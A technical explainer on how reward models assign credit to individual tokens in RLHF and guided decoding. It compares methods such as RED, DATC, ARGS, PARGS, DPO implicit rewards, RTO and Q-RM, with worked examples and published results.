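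Since every token gets the label of the final answer, the labels don't show where a solution went wrong. For example, suppose a problem has three boxes of twelve eggs and five eggs break, so that 31 are left. If a solution correctly calculates 3 × 12 = 36 but then writes 36 − 5 = 32, every token is labeled 0, even those in the correct first step. If another solution makes two mistakes, 3 × 12 = 35 and 35 − 5 = 31, every token is labeled 1 because the final answer happens to be right. Over many solutions, correct steps lead to correct answers more often, so the model can still learn indirectly to tell good reasoning from bad.

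Lambert also describes a simpler loss that averages the outputs over the whole solution and then converts the average into one probability. This makes the individual outputs much harder to interpret, because the loss depends only on their average and a single output needn't predict whether the solution is correct. For example, outputs of 3, 0 and 0 have the same average as 1, 1 and 1, so both give the solution a 73% chance of being correct. Converting each output separately would give probabilities of 95%, 50% and 50% in the first case and 73% at every token in the second.

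The name "outcome reward model" can mislead, because some papers use it for a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Lambert classes such networks as ordinary pairwise reward models. Their scores before the final token have no training target, even though the labels come from the same answer checks.

### Process reward models

A *process reward model* learns from labels for the separate steps of a solution. The software puts a marker, such as a line break, at the end of each step and attaches the step's label to it. If y_k is 1 when step k is correct and 0 when it isn't, and p_k is the model's probability that the step is correct given the problem and the steps so far, then

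loss = −Σ [y_k log p_k + (1 − y_k) log(1 − p_k)], over all the steps

For the solution that ends in 32, the first step now has the label 1 and the second has the label 0. Both steps of the lucky solution have the label 0. These labels show where the mistakes are, which the outcome labels can't do. But somebody has to judge every step, whereas a program can check a final answer.

Many process reward models use three labels instead of two: 1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect. The head then has three outputs at each position, one for each label, rather than a single score. An engineer has to turn these outputs into probabilities before using them.

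A high score from a process reward model at the end of a step means that the step is probably correct, not that the solution is likely to succeed. A solution can open with several true but useless statements that each deserve a high score. An outcome reward model might give the same opening a low score, because solutions that begin that way seldom reach the answer. The loss for a process reward model doesn't include its outputs between the end-of-step markers, so the scores there are as unconstrained as those before the EOS token under the sequence-wise loss.

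The table lists what each loss trains and how to read a score before the end of a response:

| Training loss | Positions with a target | Target | How to read an earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-wise pairwise | The two end scores | Which response people preferred | No defined meaning, though it may correlate with the end score |
| Token-wise pairwise | From the first difference to the end of the longer response, including padding | Which response people preferred | Roughly how often this opening belongs to the preferred response, compared with an opening of equal length |
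| Bradley–Terry on all prefixes | Sampled openings of equal length | Which full response people preferred | How likely this opening is to belong to the preferred response, compared with another |
| Best continuation | End scores and openings of chosen responses | The highest score possible after one more token | The score of the best response that could follow |
| Outcome reward model | Every token of the solution | Whether the final answer is correct | The log-odds that a solution with this opening will end correctly |
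| Process reward model | The end of each step | Whether the step is correct | The chance that the step is correct at a marker, and no defined meaning elsewhere |

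## Using per-token scores to train and steer a language model

The standard loss sets no target for prefix scores, but several methods use them. In reinforcement learning, prefix scores can provide a reward at every token instead of a single reward at the EOS token. During generation, they can help choose the next token or decide which drafts to abandon, without changing the language model.

### Rewarding each change in the score

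Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, make each token's reward the change in prefix score at that token:

token reward_t = prefix score_t − prefix score_(t−1)

For the first token, the earlier score is the reward model's output for the prompt alone. In the sum of all the rewards, every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only two terms remain:

sum of token rewards = end score − score of the prompt alone

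The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so RED splits the end score among the tokens, apart from a constant for each prompt. RED needs no extra training, and the usual KL penalty still applies to each token.

Huang and colleagues' summary that ends "leave me alone?" gives these rewards:

| Token | Prefix score | Token reward |
|---|---|---|
| leave | −4.63 | – |
| me | −3.93 | 0.70 |
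| alone | −1.83 | 2.10 |
| ? | 0.24 | 2.07 |
| EOS | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The last four tokens receive a total reward of 5.28. The tokens from the second one to "leave" receive only 0.24 in total, because the score started at −4.87.

This credit probably reflects the approaching end of the text more than its quality. In Huang and colleagues' models, scores at earlier tokens are almost always negative, and human-written summaries average zero at the EOS token, so even an average summary's score has to rise to about zero by its last token. Only the part of the rise beyond what is usual near an ending could be a sign of quality.

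Li and colleagues asked 20 people to judge whether the token rewards in ten responses each highlighted the most important words. The participants called 97% of the examples reasonable. But the questionnaire included no shuffled or random rewards for comparison, so it's unclear how many of those they would also have accepted.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Li and colleagues are right that RED has the same best policy as the ordinary reward, because subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change which policy is best. Their second argument has a less favorable consequence for their method.

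*Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, gives every partial response a number called its potential and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step. RED uses the prefix score as the potential and sets the potential to zero once the response is over. At the EOS token above, the ordinary reward is 0.65 and the potential changes from 0.24 to 0, so the shaped reward is 0.65 − 0.24 = 0.41, as in the table.

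With an exact critic, shaping doesn't change the advantages either. Suppose the policy has written "Boil it for" and is equally likely to finish with response A, which scores 1.2, or response B, which scores −0.3. It then writes "ten", which makes A certain. If the prefix score is −2 at "for" and −1.5 at "ten", and there is no KL penalty, the calculation is:

| | Ordinary reward | RED |
|---|---|---|
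| Expected reward still to come, before "ten" | 0.45 | 2.45 |
| Reward for "ten" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward still to come, after "ten" | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Advantage of "ten" | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An exact critic would cancel everything that RED adds, so PPO would make the same update with either reward. RED can therefore help only while the critic is inaccurate, by speeding up learning or reducing noise.

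RED is equivalent to keeping the ordinary rewards and adding the prefix score to each of the critic's predictions. This helps if the prefix scores bring the predictions closer to the true values. In the example, the prefix scores don't help a new critic that predicts zero everywhere, because −2 is further from the true value of 0.45 than 0 is. If the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, its predictions already contain the prefix scores, and RED counts them twice. The one-step estimate for "alone" would then start at 4.20 instead of 2.10.

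### Results with PPO

Li and colleagues tested RED with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with ordinary PPO and with *attention-based credit* (ABC), a 2024 method by Chan and colleagues. ABC divides the end score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which show how much the network draws on each token. Attention weights are never negative, so all the tokens in a response get rewards with the same sign. These rewards also depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. A token with 10% of the attention gets 0.065 from an end score of 0.65, but 1.065 if every score is 10 points higher. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the differences that RED uses.

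The table gives the average reward on test prompts. For the last column, GPT-4 compared responses from the RED policy with those from ordinary PPO, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Task and language model | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED | RED wins – losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 | 33.0% – 19.5% |
| Questions, LLaMA 3 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 | 41.0% – 29.0% |
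| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | – | 4.504 | – |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 51.5% – 43.5% |
| Summaries, LLaMA 3 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 | 51.5% – 46.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | – | 1.668 | – |

RED had the highest reward every time. Its advantage was clear on questions, but GPT-4 was nearly evenly divided on summaries. Twenty people also chose among responses from the fine-tuned model, PPO and RED. They chose RED's answers to questions 42.0% of the time and PPO's 23.5%. For summaries, they chose RED's 46.5% of the time and PPO's 36.5%.

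Faster learning could explain much of RED's advantage over ordinary PPO. On the question task, the RED policy moved further from the reference model, with especially large changes early in training. All the methods trained for the same number of passes, so ordinary PPO might have caught up with longer training or larger updates.

Two further tests fit this explanation. In one, Li and colleagues added random noise to every token reward and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat ordinary PPO when the noise varied as much as the rewards, so precise credit for each token doesn't seem essential. But the noise averaged zero, so the test doesn't cover systematic errors, such as high rewards at the end of every response.

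In the other test, the researchers spread the prompt's score evenly over the tokens, so that the rewards added up to exactly the end score. In theory this does not change the best policy. The average reward on training prompts was almost the same (3.339, compared with 3.345 for normal RED), but on test prompts it fell from 3.475 to 2.772. This drop of 0.7 points is about a third of RED's lead over PPO.

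### Results without a critic

RLOO and GRPO have no critic to cancel the added rewards, so the effect of RED depends on how the software uses those rewards. If the software adds up each response's token rewards before comparing responses, RED changes nothing. For example, if the prompt alone scores −5, the four responses in the earlier RLOO example have totals of 6.2, 5.6, 5.1 and 4.7, and the first one still gets an advantage of 1.07.

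If the software instead gives each token the sum of the rewards from that point on, "me" in the summary gets 5.28 and the EOS token gets 0.41 before any comparison with other responses. A third option is to give each token only its own reward. Then a token that lowers the prefix score but leads to an excellent ending gets no credit for that ending, and the argument that the best policy stays the same no longer applies.

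In Li and colleagues' question-answering experiments, RED raised RLOO's test reward from −0.079 to 0.253 but lowered its reward on training prompts from 1.264 to 0.298. On a task that combined helpfulness and safety, RED raised RLOO's helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44.2% to 37.0%. Unless these differences are due to chance, the software can't simply have added up the per-token rewards.

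RED did much worse with GRPO when Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with reference answers, plain GRPO won 37.4% of the time and GRPO with RED won 13.2%. People who chose the best response from four methods preferred plain GRPO on 20 of 120 prompts and GRPO with RED on 4. The researchers were testing a rival method and don't explain how they adapted RED to GRPO, so the adaptation could be at fault. Still, RED's success with PPO doesn't automatically carry over to GRPO.

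### Rewarding sentences first

A single token may be too small a unit to assign credit to. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and they usually can't tell either from one token. Li and colleagues mention an earlier approach that rewards short segments of text, but it requires people to label the segments. Another approach, MA-RLHF, groups several tokens into one action.

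Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, divide the end score among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. To measure a sentence's influence, they delete one word from it and score the whole response again, up to three times per sentence. They compare the changes in score with the changes in the sentence's embedding, then convert the results into shares of the end score. The conversion uses a formula from bargaining theory designed to keep any sentence from losing nearly all its share. A small network, trained along with the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

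Suppose a response scores 1.2, its first sentence has a share of 70%, and one token has a quarter of that sentence's share. The sentence gets 0.84 and the token gets 0.21. During training, the software uses these shares to adjust the response's advantage:

token advantage = response advantage × [(1 − m) + m × token share / average share]

Here m sets how much a token's share affects its advantage, and the software limits the ratio of that share to the average to avoid extreme values. If m is 0.5 and a token has twice the average share, its advantage is 1.5 times the response's. A bad sentence in a good response can therefore get less reinforcement than the others, but training won't push the policy away from it.

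The edited responses are complete texts, so S2T-RLHF uses end scores and avoids the problem of untrained prefix scores. But it has to run the reward model many more times. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a training step took 21.2 seconds, including 8.8 seconds to score the edited responses. A step took 11.7 seconds with ordinary PPO, 13.2 with ABC, and 27.0 with SCAR, which estimates each token's contribution to the score using Shapley values, a method from game theory.

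The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A larger reward model then compared its responses with those of other policies:

| Opponent | S2T-RLHF wins | S2T-RLHF losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 51.1% | 39.5% |
| ABC | 48.7% | 43.8% |
| SCAR | 45.8% | 44.1% |

On this dataset and four others, S2T-RLHF won 12 of the 15 match-ups. It lost the other three to ABC and SCAR on data about toxic language and attempts to get around safety training. It did better with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and two smaller policies, beating ordinary PPO by 58.1% to 28.4% and by 56.8% to 29.8%.

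Much of the method may be unnecessary. When Chen and colleagues gave every sentence an equal share and kept the rest of the method, the policy beat ordinary PPO by 51.4% to 38.8%. With the bargaining formula, it won by 53.3% to 38.3%. Equal shares don't require scoring any edited responses, so they would avoid most of the extra computation.

The evidence that S2T-RLHF makes training more stable is also mixed. In the first 1,000 steps, the average change in the training objective between steps was 0.001 for S2T-RLHF and 0.011 for ordinary PPO, but the uncertainty around both figures is larger than the difference. Late in training, the S2T-RLHF policy was further from the reference model and its rewards varied more. In a single illustrative comparison at a high learning rate, the training rewards of ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while those of S2T-RLHF didn't.

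### Using the gradient of the end score

DATC, a method by Hu and colleagues, varies GRPO's advantage from token to token, based on how a change in the policy's choice would affect the end score.

The reward model first scores the complete response. A backward pass through the network then shows how a small change in each token's embedding would affect the end score. From this the software estimates, for every token b the policy could have written at a position, how much better the end score would be with b than with the policy's average choice. If this difference is C_b and the policy gives b a probability of p_b, the credit for the token that the policy actually wrote, a, is

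credit = (p_a C_a − Σ p_b² C_b) / s

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and s is the spread of end scores among the responses to the prompt. The second term is there because raising one token's probability lowers the others'.

Suppose the only options after "Boil it for" are "ten" and "a", the policy gives them equal probability, and "ten" would raise the end score by 2 points compared with "a". The differences from the average are 1 and −1. If s is 1, "ten" gets a credit of 0.5 − (0.25 − 0.25) = 0.5. If the policy already gives "ten" a probability of 90%, the differences are 0.2 and −1.8, and the credit is only 0.036 because there is little left to gain from making "ten" more likely.

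The software turns the credits into weights that average 1:

weight_t = T × exp(A × credit_t / τ) / Σ exp(A × credit / τ)

T is the number of tokens, A is the response's advantage, and τ controls how unequal the weights can be. If a response has two tokens with credits of 0.5 and 0.036, and A and τ are both 1, the weights are 1.23 and 0.77. If A is −1, the weights swap, so the token with the lower credit is suppressed more. In practice, the software rescales the credits within each response and keeps the weights between 0.25 and 4.

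Hu and colleagues compared DATC with GRPO in four settings. The figures are win rates against reference answers, and those for DATC are averages over three training runs:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, lightly fine-tuned | 37.4% | 49.6% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, official chat version | 72.8% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
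| Llama 3.1 8B, lightly fine-tuned | 9.7% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, official chat version | 21.6% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

The gains are large for the first model, but for the official Qwen3 chat version they are smaller than the variation between DATC's own runs. People preferred DATC on 78 of 120 prompts in the four-way comparison, which used the first model. Training with DATC took 5.7% to 9.1% more processor time than training with GRPO.

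Unlike RED's noise test, a control experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that it matters which tokens get the credit. When they shuffled the weights within each response, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below plain GRPO's.

DATC has stricter requirements than RED. The policy and the reward model must use the same tokens, and the software needs access to the reward model's gradients, so a server that returns only scores isn't enough. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so its estimate may be poor when one word replaces another, which is a large change. DATC also treats the positions in a response as independent, although one set of parameters controls them all. A single-step test partly addresses this simplification. Over 100 batches, the gain predicted under this assumption had a correlation of 0.59 with a prediction based on the actual change in parameters.

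### Steering the next token

A reward model can also guide a language model that nobody trains further. ARGS, a method by Khanov and colleagues from 2024, adds the prefix score to the logarithm of each candidate token's probability:

adjusted score = log(probability) + w × prefix score including the candidate

The weight w sets how strongly the prefix scores influence the choice of token. Suppose that after "Boil it for", the language model gives "a" a probability of 0.5 and "ten" a probability of 0.4, and the prefix scores are 0.2 with "a" and 1.0 with "ten". With w = 1, the adjusted scores are −0.49 for "a" and 0.08 for "ten", so ARGS picks "ten".

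All the candidates follow the same text and have the same length, so a general drift in prefix scores over the response cancels out. The EOS token is an exception because its score is a trained end score, while the others are prefix scores. If ending the response scores 0.65 and continuing scores −3, the guidance multiplies the odds of stopping by 38, even if the response needs another sentence.

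Rashid and colleagues fix ARGS by training the reward model on prefixes. Their version, PARGS, takes the ten most probable tokens at each step, adjusts their scores as ARGS does and samples one. For the summarization task, the extra training took about two hours on four graphics processors. The average reward rose from 1.64 with as many prefixes as full responses to 2.36 with twice as many.

Even well-trained prefix scores don't reproduce the policy that reinforcement learning aims for. To match it, the guidance at each step would have to use the logarithm of the average of exp(end score / β) over all the language model's possible continuations, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. In the earlier example, one opening leads equally often to scores of 6 and −6, and another always leads to 4. Multiplied by β, the logarithm for the first opening is 5.31 when β = 1, which is higher than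 the second opening's 4, but only 1.70 when β = 10. The right score therefore depends on β and lies between the average end score and the best one.

Calculating this exactly is infeasible because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Rashid and colleagues prove that their method instead samples in proportion to the ratio of two policies, one for openings of the current length and one for openings one token shorter.

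They compared the methods on Reddit summaries, on Anthropic's dialogues and on the general requests in UltraFeedback. These are average rewards for 100 responses, as measured by a reward model trained on full responses:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogues | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
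| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |

ARGS beat unguided generation on all three tasks, by a wide margin on summaries. The untrained prefix scores must therefore have contained useful information for summaries. PARGS had a clear lead over ARGS only on summaries, where GPT-4 preferred its responses 73% of the time. On dialogues, the two methods differed by 0.09, about half the standard error of either figure. On general requests, GPT-4 preferred PARGS in 42% of cases and ARGS in 35%, with the rest tied.

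Generating ten responses and keeping the best one gave much higher rewards than PARGS on dialogues and general requests. GPT-4 rated the best of ten higher in 53% of cases on dialogues and 52% on general requests, compared with 36% and 29% for PARGS.

Guidance may also make the output worse. Rashid and colleagues tested it on English-to-German translation using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The unguided model scored 31.7, ARGS scored 29.4, and a version of PARGS that always takes the top token scored 33.2. Each score is uncertain by about 3.5 points, so this is only weak evidence that ARGS makes translations worse.

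### The cost of guidance

With ten candidates per step, the reward model runs ten times for every token, which takes a lot of computation if it is nearly as large as the language model. Rashid and colleagues estimate that guidance added 4.3 times the language model's own computation for GPT-2 Large, but only 0.47 times for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, because the reward model was about 20 times smaller than Llama 2. Generating ten responses instead of one always adds nine times the language model's computation for a single response.

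Those estimates count arithmetic operations and leave out waiting time. The reward model must finish before the language model can start on the next token, whereas the language model can generate ten separate responses in parallel. Rashid and colleagues (2025) report that guided generation averaged 19.4 seconds per Reddit summary. Their best-continuation network, FaRMA, scores all the candidates in one run, which cut the time to 2.99 seconds.

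The FaRMA paper describes the method's responses as competitive in quality with those of earlier guided methods and of language models trained on preferences. However, engineers have to train a new network whose vocabulary matches the language model's.

### Stopping weak drafts early

Best-of-N sampling uses most of its computation on responses it throws away. Speculative Rejection starts many responses at once, scores them while they are incomplete, stops the lowest-scoring ones and continues the rest. It then returns the finished response with the highest end score. Its developers report rewards similar to best-of-N with 16 to 32 times less computation.

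The method can work with fairly poor prefix scores because it only has to avoid dropping the best drafts. Suppose there are 100 drafts, partial and final scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, and their correlation is 0.5. If the software stops the half with the lowest partial scores, the draft that would have had the highest final score survives about 92% of the time. With no correlation, it would survive half the time. Token-by-token guidance relies much more on the scores because they influence every token, and each choice affects all the later ones.

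The main risk is that the method saves computation by stopping a response that starts badly but would have ended well, such as one that gives background before the answer. Like best-of-N, the method selects for the end score, so any errors in that score also affect which responses it selects.

### Which methods need a new reward model

Most of these methods work with an ordinary reward model trained only on end scores, but they don't all use its prefix scores:

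| Method | Reward model | What the method uses |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Unchanged | Changes in prefix score |
| ABC | Unchanged | End score and attention weights |
| S2T-RLHF | Unchanged, plus a small network for token shares | End scores of edited responses |
| DATC | Unchanged | Gradient of the end score |
| ARGS | Unchanged | Prefix scores of candidate tokens |
| Speculative Rejection | Unchanged | Prefix scores of drafts |
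| PARGS | Retrained on prefixes | Prefix scores of candidate tokens |
| FaRMA | New network and loss | Scores for every possible next token |
| Controlled decoding | Separate scorer trained on the reward model's end scores | Expected end score of each opening |

Only the results for RED, ARGS and Speculative Rejection are evidence about the prefix scores of an ordinary reward model, because the gains from S2T-RLHF and DATC come from better use of the end score, and those from PARGS and FaRMA depend on new training.

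## Token rewards derived from a language model's own probabilities

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. As a by-product, it also provides a reward for each token without a linear head. This reward is calculated by comparing the token's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model. It is positive if the trained model gives the token a higher probability, and negative if it gives a lower one.

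### From the best policy back to the reward

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy, π*, under a KL penalty of strength β:

π*(response) = π_ref(response) × exp(r / β) / Z

Here r is the response's reward, and Z is the sum of π_ref × exp(r / β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, write the objective for any policy π as the average of r − β log(π / π_ref) over its responses. Substituting the formula turns the objective into

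β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when π equals π*.

Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible response. *Direct Preference Optimization* avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the pairwise loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's. DPO therefore uses β log(π / π_ref) as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly. This score is called the *implicit reward*, and the output of a linear head is called an *explicit reward*.

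Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each, their rewards are 1.2 and −0.3, and β is 1. Then Z is 2.03, and the best policy gives A 82% and B 18%. The implicit rewards are 0.49 and −1.01. Both are 0.71 below the true rewards, so the gap between them is still 1.5.

An implicit reward of zero means that the trained model and the reference model give the response the same probability. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses is −β times a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the models differ. When engineers fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, as they often do, even those responses tend to lose reward during DPO. In an experiment on Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them grew.

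### A sum over tokens

The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too:

implicit reward = Σ β × [log π(token_t) − log π_ref(token_t)]

The KL penalty in PPO uses the same kind of log ratio with the opposite sign. But the penalty uses the policy still being trained, while the implicit reward uses a model that has finished DPO.

The outputs of a linear head don't add up in this way:

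| | Linear head | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Number at one token | Score of the text so far | Contribution of that token |
| Score of the response | The last number | The sum of the numbers |
| Effect of the standard loss on earlier numbers | No direct target | Trains their sum |

The running total of DPO's per-token terms corresponds to a reward model's score for a prefix, so a single term corresponds to the change in score from one prefix to the next. RED uses this change as a token reward.

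### What each term means

Let V be the best achievable value of the objective from a partial response onwards, counting both future rewards and future KL penalties. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for the best policy,

β log(π*(token) / π_ref(token)) = token's own reward + V after the token − V before it

The right-hand side is the token's advantage under the best policy. If the whole reward arrives at the EOS token, each earlier term is the change in V.

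In the egg example, suppose the reference model has written "Boil it for" and is equally likely to finish with A or B. V is then 0.71. Choosing "ten" makes A certain and raises V to 1.2, so "ten" gets 0.49. Choosing "a" makes B certain and lowers V to −0.3, so "a" gets −1.01. The other tokens get zero because they don't change which response will result. This includes the EOS token. For A, the final reward of 1.2 cancels the fall in V from 1.2 to 0.

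This calculation assumes the exact best policy. To see what a trained model does, Rafailov and colleagues inserted two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the "entry level position" to a "management position". The DPO terms picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere, although the model had learned only from judgments of whole summaries. The researchers treat this as an early qualitative sign and call for larger studies.

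The formula also turns the search for the best response into a search for the most probable response under the DPO model, because the intermediate values of V cancel when the terms for a partial response are added up. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with *beam search*, which keeps several candidate texts at each step. On 256 prompts, keeping five candidates improved the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, a typical sign of over-optimization.

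### Why pairs cannot settle the split

People judge only complete responses, so their choices can't show how much each word contributed. Rafailov and colleagues express this with the potential functions that also appear in the argument for RED. Adding the change in any potential to each token's reward leaves every preference probability and the best policy the same, provided the potential is zero at the end of every response. For example, these three sets of rewards for response A are equivalent if response B's rewards change in the same way:

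| Token in response A | All reward at the end | DPO terms | DPO terms plus a potential of 3 after "ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten | 0 | 0.49 | 3.49 |
| minutes | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| EOS | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for A | 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Total for B | −0.3 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

All three predict that 82% of people will prefer A. But a display that colours words by their rewards would show "minutes" as neutral in the first two cases and as a serious mistake in the third.

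DPO can't produce the last column, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. A reward of 3.49 for "ten" would require a probability of about 16. The DPO terms would therefore be unique if the data determined the reward of every possible response, but they would depend on β, the reference model and the form of the penalty as well as on people's preferences. For example, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) starts from a KL penalty that weights tokens unequally and derives a different, token-weighted reward.

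Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible responses, and the loss depends only on each response's total. A network can raise that total by making any of the response's tokens more probable. In a maths example from *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the DPO terms were large at line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect solution, but not at important amounts such as "$133".

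The terms also shift during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) compares their sizes at earlier checkpoints with those at the final one. The overall ranking of tokens gets closer to the final ranking as training proceeds, but the overlap between the top 20% of tokens remains limited. Which tokens have the largest terms therefore depends partly on when training stops. Methods still build on these terms. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), for example, adds token-level risk scores to the ordinary DPO loss.

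### Using the terms as rewards

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method in *DPO Meets PPO*, first trains a model with DPO and then uses its terms as rewards in PPO:

token reward = β₁ log(π_dpo / π_ref) − β₂ log(π / π_ref), plus a weighted end score at the last token

The first term rewards tokens that DPO made more probable, and the second is the usual KL penalty. The end score comes from a separate reward model and helps keep responses from becoming extremely long or short.

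In theory, token rewards can reduce the number of responses a learner has to try. With a vocabulary of A tokens and a response length of H, finding the best response may take A^H tries if the learner sees only the total reward for each response. If it sees the true reward of every token, A^(ξ+1) tries can be enough, where ξ is smaller when a strong language model gives the best response a higher probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a length of three and ξ = 1, that means four tries instead of eight. The proof doesn't guarantee RTO the same reduction, because DPO provides estimates of the token rewards rather than their true values.

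In the experiments, all the methods started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and used preference data from UltraFeedback. RTO took its end score from a reward model with 1 billion parameters, while ordinary PPO used one with 8 billion. The researchers also moved the DPO terms to different places. The win rates below include a correction for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard:

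| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| PPO with the end score only | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| PPO, DPO terms all moved to the EOS token | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| PPO, DPO terms moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO, DPO terms at every token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO, with the DPO total subtracted at the last token | 27.5% | 19.2% |

In the last row, subtracting the total means that the DPO terms add nothing to a response's overall reward and affect only when the reward arrives. The policy still did about as well as with normal RTO, so most of the gain comes from the timing.

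This version is potential-based shaping, with the running total of DPO terms as the potential. As with RED, an exact critic would cancel the shaping, so the benefit must come from helping an inexact critic. RTO learned faster, matching PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. Faster learning may not be the whole benefit, because RTO kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off.

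*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (Chen, Wang and Yan, 2026) uses similar log ratios to correct a model that has changed too much. The method first trains a *teacher* on one fixed batch of responses, with rewards from checks of maths answers instead of human preferences. The teacher gets dozens of updates, while standard methods often stop after about four, and there is only a weak limit on how far it can change. Each token's reward is then log(π_teacher / π_old), where π_old is the model before this training. A *student* starts from the old model and learns from these token rewards, with PPO's clipping to keep its changes small.

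The student matched or beat the teacher with a much smaller KL divergence from the old model, so much of the change in the teacher's probabilities was unnecessary for better answers. This supports the concern that a token can have a large log ratio without contributing much to the answer's quality. Chen, Wang and Yan also found that a teacher that performs worse than the old model can still supply useful rewards if the log ratio is built differently.

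### A separate model for token rewards

Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that one network shouldn't both generate text and supply rewards, because a model can be confident about a wrong answer. Their *Q-function reward model* (Q-RM) is a separate network that gives a number Z to each token, based on the text before it. It trains on pairs with the loss

loss = −log σ(β × (average Z of chosen − average Z of rejected) − γ)

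where β is 0.2 and γ is a fixed margin of 2. There is no reference model, and using averages keeps longer responses from gaining an advantage just by having more tokens.

The theory treats Z as a substitute for the total reward still to come after choosing a token. To simplify the loss, it assumes that the best policy is almost certain of every token, which makes a normalizing term small enough to drop. It also replaces an offset that varies between pairs with the constant γ. The loss depends only on an average, so moving credit from one token to another in the same response doesn't change it. The good results below are therefore evidence that the trained network splits credit usefully, but they don't show that the pairs determine the split.

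The researchers paired correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, taken from nine language models' answers. This gave 45,364 pairs for the school-level GSM8K set and 94,941 for the harder MATH set. They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. The table shows how often the policy's first answer was correct. REINFORCE is simpler than PPO and has no critic here.

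| Reward | GSM8K, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, PPO | MATH, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End score only | 66.3% | 67.6% | 27.2% | 29.6% |
| DPO terms | 68.7% | 68.5% | 27.4% | 26.6% |
| Q-RM | 72.2% | 72.1% | 33.0% | 34.5% |

The PPO comparison favours Q-RM because it uses a discount factor of 0.9, whereas RLHF normally uses 1. At 0.9, a reward that arrives 50 tokens later counts for only 0.5% of its value, which severely weakens a score given only at the end of the response. Q-RM subtracts the critic's prediction directly from Z, so it doesn't need to carry a reward back from the end. Its lead under REINFORCE is therefore better evidence, as are tests in which it still did best with a reward model the same size as the policy.

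The advantage was smaller on general requests. On AlpacaEval 2, Q-RM with REINFORCE won 29.3% of comparisons and the end score won 26.4%, with standard errors of about 1.4 points. With PPO, another token-level reward model did slightly better than Q-RM.

On GSM8K pairs, Q-RM ranked responses less accurately than both the ordinary reward model and the DPO model, yet training with it produced the best policy. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better feedback on individual tokens, which a test of whole responses doesn't measure.

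### Accuracy compared with a linear head

A linear head usually ranks whole responses better than DPO's implicit reward. The 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work tested both with the same preference pairs in the same order and nearly identical settings. DPO had lower validation accuracy at all three model sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and with all four random seeds.

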